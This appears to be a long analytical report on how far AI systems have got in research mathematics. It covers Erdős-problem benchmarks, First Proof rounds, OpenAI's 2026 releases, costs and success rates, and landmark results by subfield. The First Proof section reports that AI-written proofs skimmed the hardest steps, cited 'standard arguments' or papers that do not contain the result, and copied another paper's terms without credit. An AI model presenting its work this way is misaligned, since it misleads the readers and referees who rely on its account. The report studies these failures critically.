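| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent of some problem about avoiding a fixed two-colorable network | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of the Erdős problems that were still open. In the set of powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), no two subsets have the same sum. The question was whether another set of *n* positive whole numbers could have this property with a much smaller largest number. Other mathematicians had got the largest number down to about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough.

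Astra solved two problems every time and three some of the time, but Epoch's 172 complete attempts on 56 of the others, two to five per problem, all failed. Total spending exceeded $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and the extra spending led to three more solutions. GPT-5's results on FrontierMath were also sharply divided, but partly because some answer keys were wrong. Wrong answer keys can't explain the divide here, although a few of the Lean statements might contain mistakes.

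For a definitive check, the model must find the argument and then write it out in Lean, including any standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. Writing it out can be much the larger job. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit-distance problem took 18 pages of prose, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the solution relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model that had the same idea but only $300 to spend would have scored zero. The test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies some other famous open problem, though mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

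Formalization can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, though. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, used much the same method on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work that lists sequences of whole numbers and what people have noticed about them. With only $50 per attempt, language models resolved 147 of these, or 30%. With $200, the best model resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. Those models also had to write Lean. The big difference is in the problems: most of the encyclopedia's conjectures have probably received little attention from anyone, while most of Bloom's 68 have defeated specialists for decades. (The encyclopedia's conjectures may also be easier to write in Lean, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

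Adamczewski also gave models access to the research literature and more elaborate ways of organizing their work, but neither raised the score. This suggests that models can already do most of what they are capable of on neglected problems with a plain setup. It is weaker evidence about famous problems, where knowing what others have tried matters more.

Bloom's list covers a narrow part of mathematics and reflects his taste and Erdős's. Seven of its problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new insight could conceivably settle all seven, and the jump in the score would then exaggerate the progress.

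Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list in less than three months. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. The 17 include solutions from any source, after any number of attempts, so the result is not comparable to Astra's 3%. It does show that problems of this caliber were being solved quickly, since AI had solved only three to five of them in all the time before August.

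### Unpublished problems and human referees

First Proof avoids the lack of known answers by using problems that mathematicians have already solved but whose proofs they have kept private. Each problem is therefore known to have a solution, and the existing proof gives a fair idea of how hard the problem is. Models answer in ordinary prose and people judge the answers, so the problems don't need to suit Lean or an automatic verifier.

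For the first round, in February 2026, the 11 organizers took ten lemmas (smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a main theorem) from their own unreleased papers. They published the statements, kept the answers encrypted and gave everyone a week to solve the problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that about five of the proofs by OpenAI's model appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two systems solved about eight problems at least in part. The best publicly available models had solved two in the organizers' own tests, and outside groups that combined several models added one more.

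The organizers treated this round as an experiment. Nobody formally graded the proofs or supervised the companies. Google said that Aletheia worked without human intervention. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. Picking the best of several proofs takes expertise and can be most of the work in research, so OpenAI's score of five can't be counted as unaided.

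In the second round, First Proof ran every system itself on the same ten problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human input. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems, absence from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, contributors had to have a short proof that needed some nonstandard insight. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, under an arrangement that stopped the companies from keeping the data. Two candidate problems dropped out, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. None of those models solved any of the final ten. This screening makes the test harder than a random sample of lemmas would be, so the scores probably understate how often such systems could help a working mathematician.

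The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because one lost an answer to a technical fault. Thirty referees met at Harvard to grade the solutions under code names, with two or three referees per solution. The passing grades were "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions", and the failing grades were "major revisions" and "not salvageable". Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. Jiang and colleagues caution that this count combines the results of all four systems, so it is not any single system's score. The best system alone passed on "six or seven" problems, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

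Human graders can find faults that Lean can't detect. The referees found that AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skim over the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof the contributor had already published for a similar question. Several solutions copied that paper's terms and even its labels without citing it, which the organizers said would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

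Grading by hand is slow, the referees must start again for every new system, and the border between minor and major revisions is a matter of opinion. The test also has only ten problems, so the pass rate of a system that passes seven has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

By the third round, in October 2026, the problems were becoming too easy. First Proof reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, and that ProofCouncil solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), solved none and cost about $2,000. Wrong answers now lost points, so systems had a reason to submit nothing when unsure. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered. Referees also now scored writing and citations separately from correctness. First Proof tested GPT-6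 Astra without a harness, and referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. Because both the scoring and the problems changed, Jiang and colleagues advise against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

Astra solved seven of the ten for under $4 per problem. On Bloom's list, it solved 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. The two tests differ in whether they require Lean, but the larger difference is probably that someone had already found a short proof of every First Proof problem, usually in the course of ordinary work. Unpublished lemmas measure whether AI can do a mathematician's routine proving, but they are a much weaker measure of whether it can solve problems that have defeated everyone.

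### How a 3% score fits with famous results

On August 1, 2026, a month before Epoch published Astra's 3%, OpenAI announced ten results that Astra had found. They included solutions to three Erdős problems and an example of a non-sofic group, a kind of infinite symmetry structure that nobody had known to exist. Bloom called the results "big news" and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, ranked them above the unit-distance result of May. A week after Epoch's announcement, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) covered Astra's release and listed more subjects in which OpenAI said it had made progress. The 3% is compatible with these advances for several reasons.

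Much of the difference comes from which problems people count. A company can try thousands of problems and announce the ones it solves. At a success rate of 3%, a list of 4,000 problems would yield 120 solutions, some of them to famous questions. OpenAI's October release, with a success rate of about 6%, is consistent with this. Epoch's list also excludes some of AI's best work because it contains only problems that were still open in August, after AI had solved the unit-distance problem and two others that Adamczewski and Bloom count as famous. If the three to five solved problems of that caliber had been included and Astra had solved them all, its score would have been 7–10%. This estimate is generous to Astra, since other models found some of those solutions.

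The Lean requirement excludes more results. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results in the October release came with a complete Lean proof. Under Epoch's rules, the other 58% would have scored nothing as released, however good the mathematics was.

Differences in spending explain less than one might expect. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of an average October result at $100–$1,000, a range that includes Epoch's $300. When Epoch spent ten times its original budget on Astra, the number of solved problems rose only from two to five. Companies do sometimes spend enormous amounts on one problem, as OpenAI did when it ran 10,000 agents on the equations of fluid flow.

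The remaining explanation is the model itself. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the October results came from an internal model, and the first round of First Proof had already shown that such models can be far ahead of public ones. The Erdős list offers a rough check. Of the 17 problems solved by late October, Astra had never solved 12. Epoch had made at least two complete attempts on all but seven of Astra's unsolved problems, so Astra had failed more than once on at least five of the 12. Luck or a few more tries could account for one or two of those. A stronger model is the likelier explanation for the rest. However, OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, and outsiders can't tell how many attempts each solution took.

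## Counting the open problems that AI has solved

Tests made of open problems are small. Bloom's list has 68 problems, while the totals in news reports about AI mathematics run into the hundreds or thousands. The advantage of a total is that it can include everything AI has solved, regardless of method or budget. But totals for the same body of work can differ by a factor of three, depending on what people choose to count.

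### The record of the Erdős problems

The longest public record is Bloom's site, which dates from early 2023, when few people expected language models to help with research. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, before language models were helping. That gives a baseline of five to six a month.

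This figure is somewhat too high as a measure of how fast people were solving problems. Mathematicians had solved some of the 111 problems years earlier, and the label changed only when somebody found or verified the old proof.

The list also grew, from nearly 1,000 problems in August 2025 to 1,179 in February 2026, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026). By August 2026 it had 1,217, of which 565 were solved and 652 open. A problem can already have a solution when Bloom adds it, so the rise in the number of solved problems is only a rough measure of how fast problems are being solved.

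A rough estimate for 2026 is still possible. In January, researchers led by Google DeepMind reported testing a model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. By August there were 48 fewer open problems than that, although Bloom had added 38 problems since February. If all of these additions were open, people and AI closed about 86 problems in seven months. If all of them arrived already solved, the number is about 48. That gives seven to twelve a month, at most about double the earlier pace. (The 700 may be a rounded figure or leave out some open problems, so the truth could lie outside this range.)

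A doubling is a smaller increase than the headlines of those months suggested. The easiest problems may have been solved first, and some of the best human solvers stopped competing. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer tries to solve them because "there is no point anymore" once AI can do it. Terence Tao has also stepped away from the site's community. AI's work partly replaced theirs, so AI's share of the solutions would have risen even if the total had not.

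Some of the increase since August 2025 would probably have happened without AI, because Bloom added a comment section that month and an active community formed around it. In November, for example, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics, used it to post progress he had made on problem 1102 without AI.

### Deciding whether AI solved a problem

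On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. Barreto believed this was the first open Erdős problem that a model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

By January 4, GPT-5.2 Pro had given the pair a solution to problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the proof, presents 728 as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own, with no earlier solution found in the literature.

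The site's wording was vague, and Barreto's first version solved the problem under one reading, perhaps not the one Erdős meant. GPT-5.2 Pro gave a new answer after a further exchange, and on January 6 Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, turned that answer into a Lean proof. The user KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems credited to AI, found none for this one.

"On its own" also needs some qualification. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made problems seem easier than they were. Price then gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until a solution looked workable. This work takes skill and time, though it supplies no mathematical ideas. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, and he relied on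 Barreto to help find mathematicians who could.

Many people skip that last step. Bloom describes a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI has written the proof, checked it and written it up, and which no human has read. A count of claimed solutions would therefore be much higher than a count of solutions that a person has checked.

### Two systematic runs

Two teams at Google DeepMind tried the site's problems in bulk, which makes it possible to calculate their success rates. In January, one team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems labeled open. AI screened the candidate solutions, which were in ordinary prose, and human experts then evaluated them. The team reported progress on 13 problems, but only four were new solutions. For the other nine, the system had found old solutions in forgotten papers.

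Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 includes solutions found by searching the literature as well as proofs. Nobody had checked independently that all 700 problems were open, and at least nine were not. Excluding those nine leaves four solved out of 691, or 0.6%, compared with 1.9% for 13 out of 700.

Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it takes a different skill from producing a new one. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a model proves only part of what Erdős asked or presents a published argument as new. If the published version was in the training data, even the model's developers may be unable to tell whether the model reproduced the argument or derived it independently.

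In May, Tsoukalas and 20 colleagues reported running AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that writes its proofs in Lean, on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and others had by then put into a shared Lean library. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether the proofs are correct, but nine resolved statements may not amount to nine solved problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes weaker and stronger variants.

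Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine statements back to seven problems and found that the agent had clearly resolved four:

| Problem | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152, 846 | the problem itself (for 26, by disproving a weaker variant, which is a stronger result) |
| 741 | two readings of the word "density"; a third remains open, though the site marks the problem as solved |
| 12 | two of three parts |
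| 138 | only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |

The team put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. *h1* (2026), a later paper on automated theorem proving, notes that this figure is conditional on success, so it leaves out the failures. In one of the paper's own experiments, all 16 runs on problem 125 ended in timeout errors, so the problem had no conditional cost even though the runs had cost money. The published figures for the full AlphaProof Nexus agent also omit the cost of AlphaProof, one of its components.

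If each of the 353 attempts, including the failures, had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement and over $26,000 per clearly resolved problem. The actual amounts may be quite different, since some failed attempts could have stopped early and others run longer.

*Eureka* (2026) reports that a basic loop solved the same nine problems as the more elaborate agent, though at greater cost on the hardest. In this loop, a model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again. The result suggests that most of the agent's ability came from the underlying language model. If so, a better model should raise the success rate even if the agent's design stays the same.

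The two runs also help set a minimum for how many Erdős problems AI had a part in solving. Aletheia's four problems and the four clear cases from AlphaProof Nexus make eight. Problem 728, the unit-distance problem and the three in OpenAI's August release bring the total to 13. Problem 1196, which Barreto and Price solved with AI and published with Tao and other mathematicians, makes 14. If people and AI closed between 48 and 86 problems from January to August, these 14 are 16–29% of them. AI's true share is probably well above this minimum, because hobbyists and students using public models produced many more solutions.

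It is hard to work out exactly what share of the solved Erdős problems AI has solved. Tao and others keep a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems, but Jiang and colleagues point out that it records many kinds of activity. One problem can also have several entries, so dividing the number of entries by the number of solved problems would give a meaningless percentage. When Jiang and colleagues consulted the wiki in September, its latest data were from June 30.

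### OpenAI's releases of August and October 2026

From August, most of the growth in the totals came from a company releasing results in batches. On August 1 OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten problems, saying that none had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Liu notes that all ten came with Lean proofs. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not disclose how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

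The only figure for how many problems the team attempted comes from a rumor in San Francisco. Persiflage (2026) reported in *OpenAI, updated*, on a mathematics blog, that the team was said to have tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions, but did not know how reliable the source was. If the figure is right and each failure cost up to $2,000, each published result could have cost as much as $100,000.

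Even if the number of attempts were reliable, the success rate might not be ten out of 500, because OpenAI may not have announced every result. A reader of the blog had heard that the company was holding many back, and Persiflage agreed that such a model could produce many publishable but less notable results. A company that announces only its best results makes its system look more dependable on hard problems than it is, and may also be hiding a higher success rate on ordinary ones.

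The October 6 release is much better documented. Its 722 papers fall into 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems tried. OpenAI counts 234 of the groups (63%) as full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that another 27% solve special cases. The remaining 10% made some other kind of progress. The success rate is about 5.9% if only full solutions count and 9.3% if all 372 groups do.

| Run | Tried | Reported successes | Rate | New full solutions | Rate |
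|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, January | 700 problems | 13 | 1.9% | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% | 4 clear cases | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, August | undisclosed (500 by rumor) | 10 | 2% by rumor | – | – |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 problems | 372 | 9.3% | 234 | 5.9% |

October's rate is the highest in either column, and its problems were probably harder on average. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 problems as major open ones, whereas the Google DeepMind teams used nearly every problem available on a site with many obscure questions. This makes the improvement more impressive than it looks from the percentages alone. But OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems and may have left out those that looked hopeless.

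Leech and colleagues don't identify the set of problems behind the 45% rate OpenAI announced earlier. That set can't be the one behind the August results if the rumor of 500 attempts is even roughly right. If the earlier set was more selective, that alone could explain the difference in success rates. Had about 830 of the 4,000 problems been as tractable as those in the earlier set, the model would still have produced 372 results even if it had failed on all the rest.

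### Cost, proofs and errors in the October release

OpenAI says the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every failure in the October release used as much, each full solution took about 51 hours, including the failures. On the same assumption, Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of $100–$1,000 per result becomes $1,700–$17,000 per full solution. For Bloom's list, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

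AlphaProof Nexus cost roughly $12,000 per statement resolved, so these figures are all of the same order of magnitude. They don't show that solutions became much cheaper between May and October. But the later solutions were not equivalent to the earlier ones, since many of them settled questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

OpenAI says that one of the strongest results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computation for its earlier work on the equations of fluid flow.

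At release, 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI said it would add more, so the share should have risen since. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies between results. It is low for the statement about the zeta function, because it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition.

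Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of the three, and that the other two depended on its construction. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Together, the withdrawn and repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722. This is a minimum, because carefully reviewing a long proof can take months.

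The withdrawals also show that some of the results depend on others, so one mistake can remove several items from the count. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta-function result, and a paper on equations with rational solutions relies on two new results from the same release.

Even so, errors probably affect the success rate less than the definition of success does. If 42% of the 234 full solutions have Lean proofs and one in ten of the others is wrong, the total would drop by about 14, and the rate from 5.9% to 5.5%. Counting special cases and partial progress as successes raises the rate from 5.9% to 9.3%.

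### How far the October release answers Tao's criticisms

Tao described the weaknesses of such evidence in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, and published a paper based on it in August. Tao's main complaint was that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao's account identifies four problems with the evidence: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and possible contamination. The October release came less than three months later and addressed some of these problems better than others.

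OpenAI's release made the most progress on the problem of unreported failures. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, so readers can calculate a success rate, which they couldn't do for the August release. But the total doesn't show how the rate varies between subfields. To work that out, outsiders would need to know which problems the model failed on. If a subfield has few solutions in the release, the model may have failed there often, or OpenAI may have posed few problems from it.

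OpenAI published the average computation used for the results, measured in hours of ChatGPT Pro, but its announcement gives no corresponding figure for the failures. Outsiders also have to guess how much computation an hour involves. Leech and colleagues estimate between 1 million and 20 million tokens per result.

Most of the evidence on how much people guided the AI comes from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's claim that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, people gave far less help than Barreto and Price did with their repeated rounds of checking. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results. Outsiders can't check the rest by rerunning the prompts, because the model is not public. An independent advisory group of mathematicians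 had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but OpenAI declined.

Contamination is the hardest criticism to answer. An open problem should have no published solution, but nine of the 13 problems that Aletheia solved from a list of lesser-known questions already had one. This is much less likely for famous problems, because specialists would have noticed a solution. The October release includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems in a ranking made by AI, and it is unlikely that many of those have forgotten proofs.

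Contamination can also take a milder form. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results, which can be legitimate research. Even famous problems, they add, can be solved by a small change to an existing method, so placing a proof on this spectrum takes an expert who knows the literature. With 722 papers appearing in one day, experts could have done this for at most a fraction of them.

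Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming to Tao's four: the lack of comparison between models. The October release has this problem too, since it covers one model on one occasion. A series of such releases would show the pace of progress only if OpenAI gave each new model the same problems, including those that earlier models had failed to solve.

### Binder's estimate of the pace in years

Simple totals become less informative as minor results accumulate. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that volunteers and their AI agents solved about 2,000 smaller problems in a few weeks through a site called Left to Solve. That is more than eight times OpenAI's 234 full solutions, but no mathematician would accept that the volunteers achieved eight times as much.

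One remedy is to count only important problems and compare the pace with the past. Damon Binder, who researches AI risk at Coefficient Giving, did this in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The blog Techno | Phil | oSoph reports the main figures. Of the 300 problems Binder ranked highest, 95 were resolved in 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people alone. Binder then fitted a straight line to past progress to estimate how long the 88 would have taken without AI. According to the blog, the last six months brought about 25 years' worth of progress, or about 50 times the normal pace.

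If the 25 years refer to those 88 problems, the earlier pace was about three and a half problems a year. The seven that people solved without AI in 2026 imply a pace of between seven and eight a year, at which the 88 would have taken less than 12 years. This isn't a better baseline, because seven is a small number and mathematicians who switched to AI are no longer counted. But it shows that a reasonable change in the baseline can halve the estimate.

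The straight line is another source of error. Mathematicians tend to solve the more tractable problems first, so the last of the 88 might have taken them much longer than the first, and 25 years could be too low. But progress also comes in bursts, when one new method makes several problems solvable at once. The estimate also depends heavily on when and how the ranking was made, because a list made after the solutions appeared could favor problems that AI had just made famous.

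Years of solved problems also measure only part of the progress in mathematics. Binder describes the aim of the subject as a better understanding of formal structures, and people who spend a decade on a famous conjecture often develop methods and theories that others go on to use, whether or not they prove it. The estimate is strong evidence that AI greatly sped up the solving of well-known problems in 2026, by a factor of tens if the baseline is roughly right, but it is much weaker evidence of how far mathematics as a whole advanced.

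## What has been solved in each subfield, and in what order

Binder's estimate treats mathematics as a single subject, so it can't show whether AI sped up topology as much as combinatorics. For individual subfields, the public record is mostly dated results. The table gives the earliest clearly documented case at each of the four levels of "reached", including both work AI did alone and work it did with people. Earlier cases may well exist, especially of publishable results, since few of those make the news. A dash means there is no separate evidence for that subfield.

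| Subfield | Exam | Publishable result | Landmark problem | High success rate on a fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | – | March 2026: a hypergraph conjecture | May 2026: unit-distance conjecture | not reached (3% of Bloom's list) |
| Number theory | – | January 2026: Erdős problem 728 | October 2026: zero-free strip for the zeta function | not reached (same list) |
| Analysis | January 2026 | October 2025: convergence of an optimization method | September 2026: Navier–Stokes with an outside force | – |
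| Algebra | January 2026 (best of four fields) | July 2026: Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | August 2026: a non-sofic group | – |
| Geometry | January 2026 (lowest of four, with topology) | – | by August 2026: complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | – |
| Topology | January 2026 (lowest of four, with geometry) | – | December 2026: exotic four-dimensional spheres | – |
| Theoretical computer science | – | August 2026: circuit complexity | October 2026: Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL | – |
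| Mathematical physics | – | October 2026: area law for two-dimensional quantum systems | October 2026: existence half of Yang–Mills | – |

The first landmarks all fall between May and early December 2026, and their order is weak evidence of which subfields are harder for AI. OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof on September 5. OpenAI released its results on the Unique Games Conjecture and the zeta function on October 6, but the manuscripts are older. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, dates the Unique Games manuscript to September 23, and the zeta function manuscript is dated September 30. Analysis, theoretical computer science and number theory reached these landmarks within 25 days of one another, apparently because OpenAI used a single internal model that it had started training in late August.

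Analysis came first of the three subfields partly because OpenAI decided to concentrate on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company assigned its agents to all the unsolved problems at once. When a related fluid problem was solved, the company moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes.

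### Exams

The exam dates in the table come from Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*. They gave five models 100 problems from final exams in 11 undergraduate subjects at Peking University, and experts graded each answer from 0 to 5. Out of 100, GPT-4 scored below 60, while several reasoning models scored above 90.

Of the five, only OpenAI's o3-mini also attempted problems from the university's PhD qualifying exams, 58 in all, covering analysis, probability, algebra, and geometry and topology. It averaged 84.4, doing best in algebra and worst in geometry and topology. Ju and Dong suggest that, if the exams are about equally hard for students, AI handles abstract algebra better than tasks that need geometric intuition.

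This is weak evidence for a difference between subfields. The 58 problems are split among four fields, about 15 each, so one answer graded 0 instead of 5 would lower a field's score by about seven points. Ju and Dong also warn that the models may have seen some of the problems in training. Even in algebra, the result depends on the test and the model. In another study they cite, DeepSeek-R1 proved 71% of a set of graduate-level algebra problems but only 33% of a set at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

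o3-mini was about a year old when the study appeared, and stronger models were available. January 2026 is therefore the latest plausible date for the exam level in these fields, and the true date is probably earlier.

### Combinatorics

At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, failed on two problems, both in combinatorics. In March 2025, Chang asked other Lean users, in *Do AI Models Struggle with Combinatorics?*, whether this was a general weakness and what might cause it.

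The number theorist Kevin Buzzard replied that there is usually one natural way to state a number theory problem in Lean, and that Mathlib often contains theorems that help. For a problem about crossing a board with hidden bombs, someone has to decide how to represent the board, and the solver may have to come up with every idea itself. Joseph Myers added that the format used for the Lean problems was awkward for combinatorics because it put each whole problem into one statement, without separate definitions. But as Chang had noted, people translated the 2024 problems by hand, so AlphaProof's failures were not due to mistranslation on its part.

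David Wärn compared two of the olympiad's problems. Problem 6, in algebra, was about an unknown function, and its proof was long and unintuitive. But nearly every intermediate step had the same form: for all *x* and *y*, if one expression equals another, then a third equals a fourth. Problem 3, in combinatorics, was about an infinite sequence. The solver had to invent a notion of "state" such that the sequence visits only finitely many states and moves predictably from one to the next. A program searching for a proof of problem 3 therefore has far more possibilities to consider, and must do a lot of work before it can tell whether its definition is good.

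Lean can't fully explain the weaker results in combinatorics. OpenAI's and Google's 2025 models worked in ordinary prose, and the one olympiad problem that both missed was again in combinatorics.

Combinatorics was nevertheless among the first subfields in which AI solved open problems. AlphaProof had to solve two particular problems, whereas in research people could try AI on hundreds and report the few successes. Aletheia, for example, found new solutions to four of 691 open Erdős problems. AI could therefore be unreliable in combinatorics and still produce some of the earliest publishable results.

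Many research questions in combinatorics also suit computer search. Ju and Dong describe a program that encoded networks as strings of 0s and 1s and learned by trial and error to build networks that might violate a conjecture. Another program alternated between local search and a neural network trained on its best results, and found a counterexample to a 30-year-old conjecture. Neither program required a new definition of the kind Wärn described.

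AI's later results in combinatorics go well beyond search. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 37 groups of combinatorics results from the October release. One proves Erdős's conjecture that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains arbitrarily long evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Another shows that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colors. Mathematicians already knew that seven are enough, so the minimum is six or seven.

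### Number theory

Less than eleven months after solving Erdős problem 728, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in number theory. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. It states that every zero whose real part is between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½.

Before October 2026, nobody could exclude zeros from any part of the strip except a sliver that keeps getting narrower. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the center line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues explain that the number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would lower this bound to roughly the square root of *x*. For *x* =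 10¹⁶, the two bounds are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

The number theorist Frank Calegari described the October theorem as an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. It was found with Claude, whereas the October theorem came from another company's model. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

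The proof at first existed only in Lean. On the day it was released, Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and the theory of symmetry. If he is right, the proof draws on some of the most advanced theory in mathematics, unlike an easy solution to a neglected problem.

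OpenAI's October release also addressed Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers.

### Analysis

The earliest publishable result in the table is Ernest Ryu's convergence proof in optimization, a field on the border of analysis. Ryu had to sort through ChatGPT's wrong proofs, so the date shows when AI became useful to an expert, rather than when it could produce such a proof alone.

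The main landmark is harder to date, because several versions of the Navier–Stokes problem were solved within three months. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. The related Euler equations describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Only some versions of the problem include a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid.

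| Equations | Outside force | Who proved that a singularity can form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | checked in Lean by August 22, announced September 7 |
| Euler | none | OpenAI | announced September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI | found September 5, announced September 8 |
| Euler | none | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | November 20 |
| Navier–Stokes | none | Alpöge and Buckmaster | November 20 |

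Tao (2026) noted in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the first result builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also relied heavily on their work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI recognized that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, but its own Euler result covers the version without one. Nearly 100 agents found that proof in about 50 hours.

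OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settles the Millennium Prize Problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one is enough. A and B state that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D state that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved C and D. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays smooth.

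This left open whether a fluid can form a singularity by itself, which many mathematicians regard as the real problem (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*). Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof answers that question. It is the stronger result, since a flow with no outside force is the case where the force is zero. Tao outlines the strategy, which experts had expected to work. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof has a Lean version, but Faisal reported on November 21 that the key numerical calculation was still unpublished.

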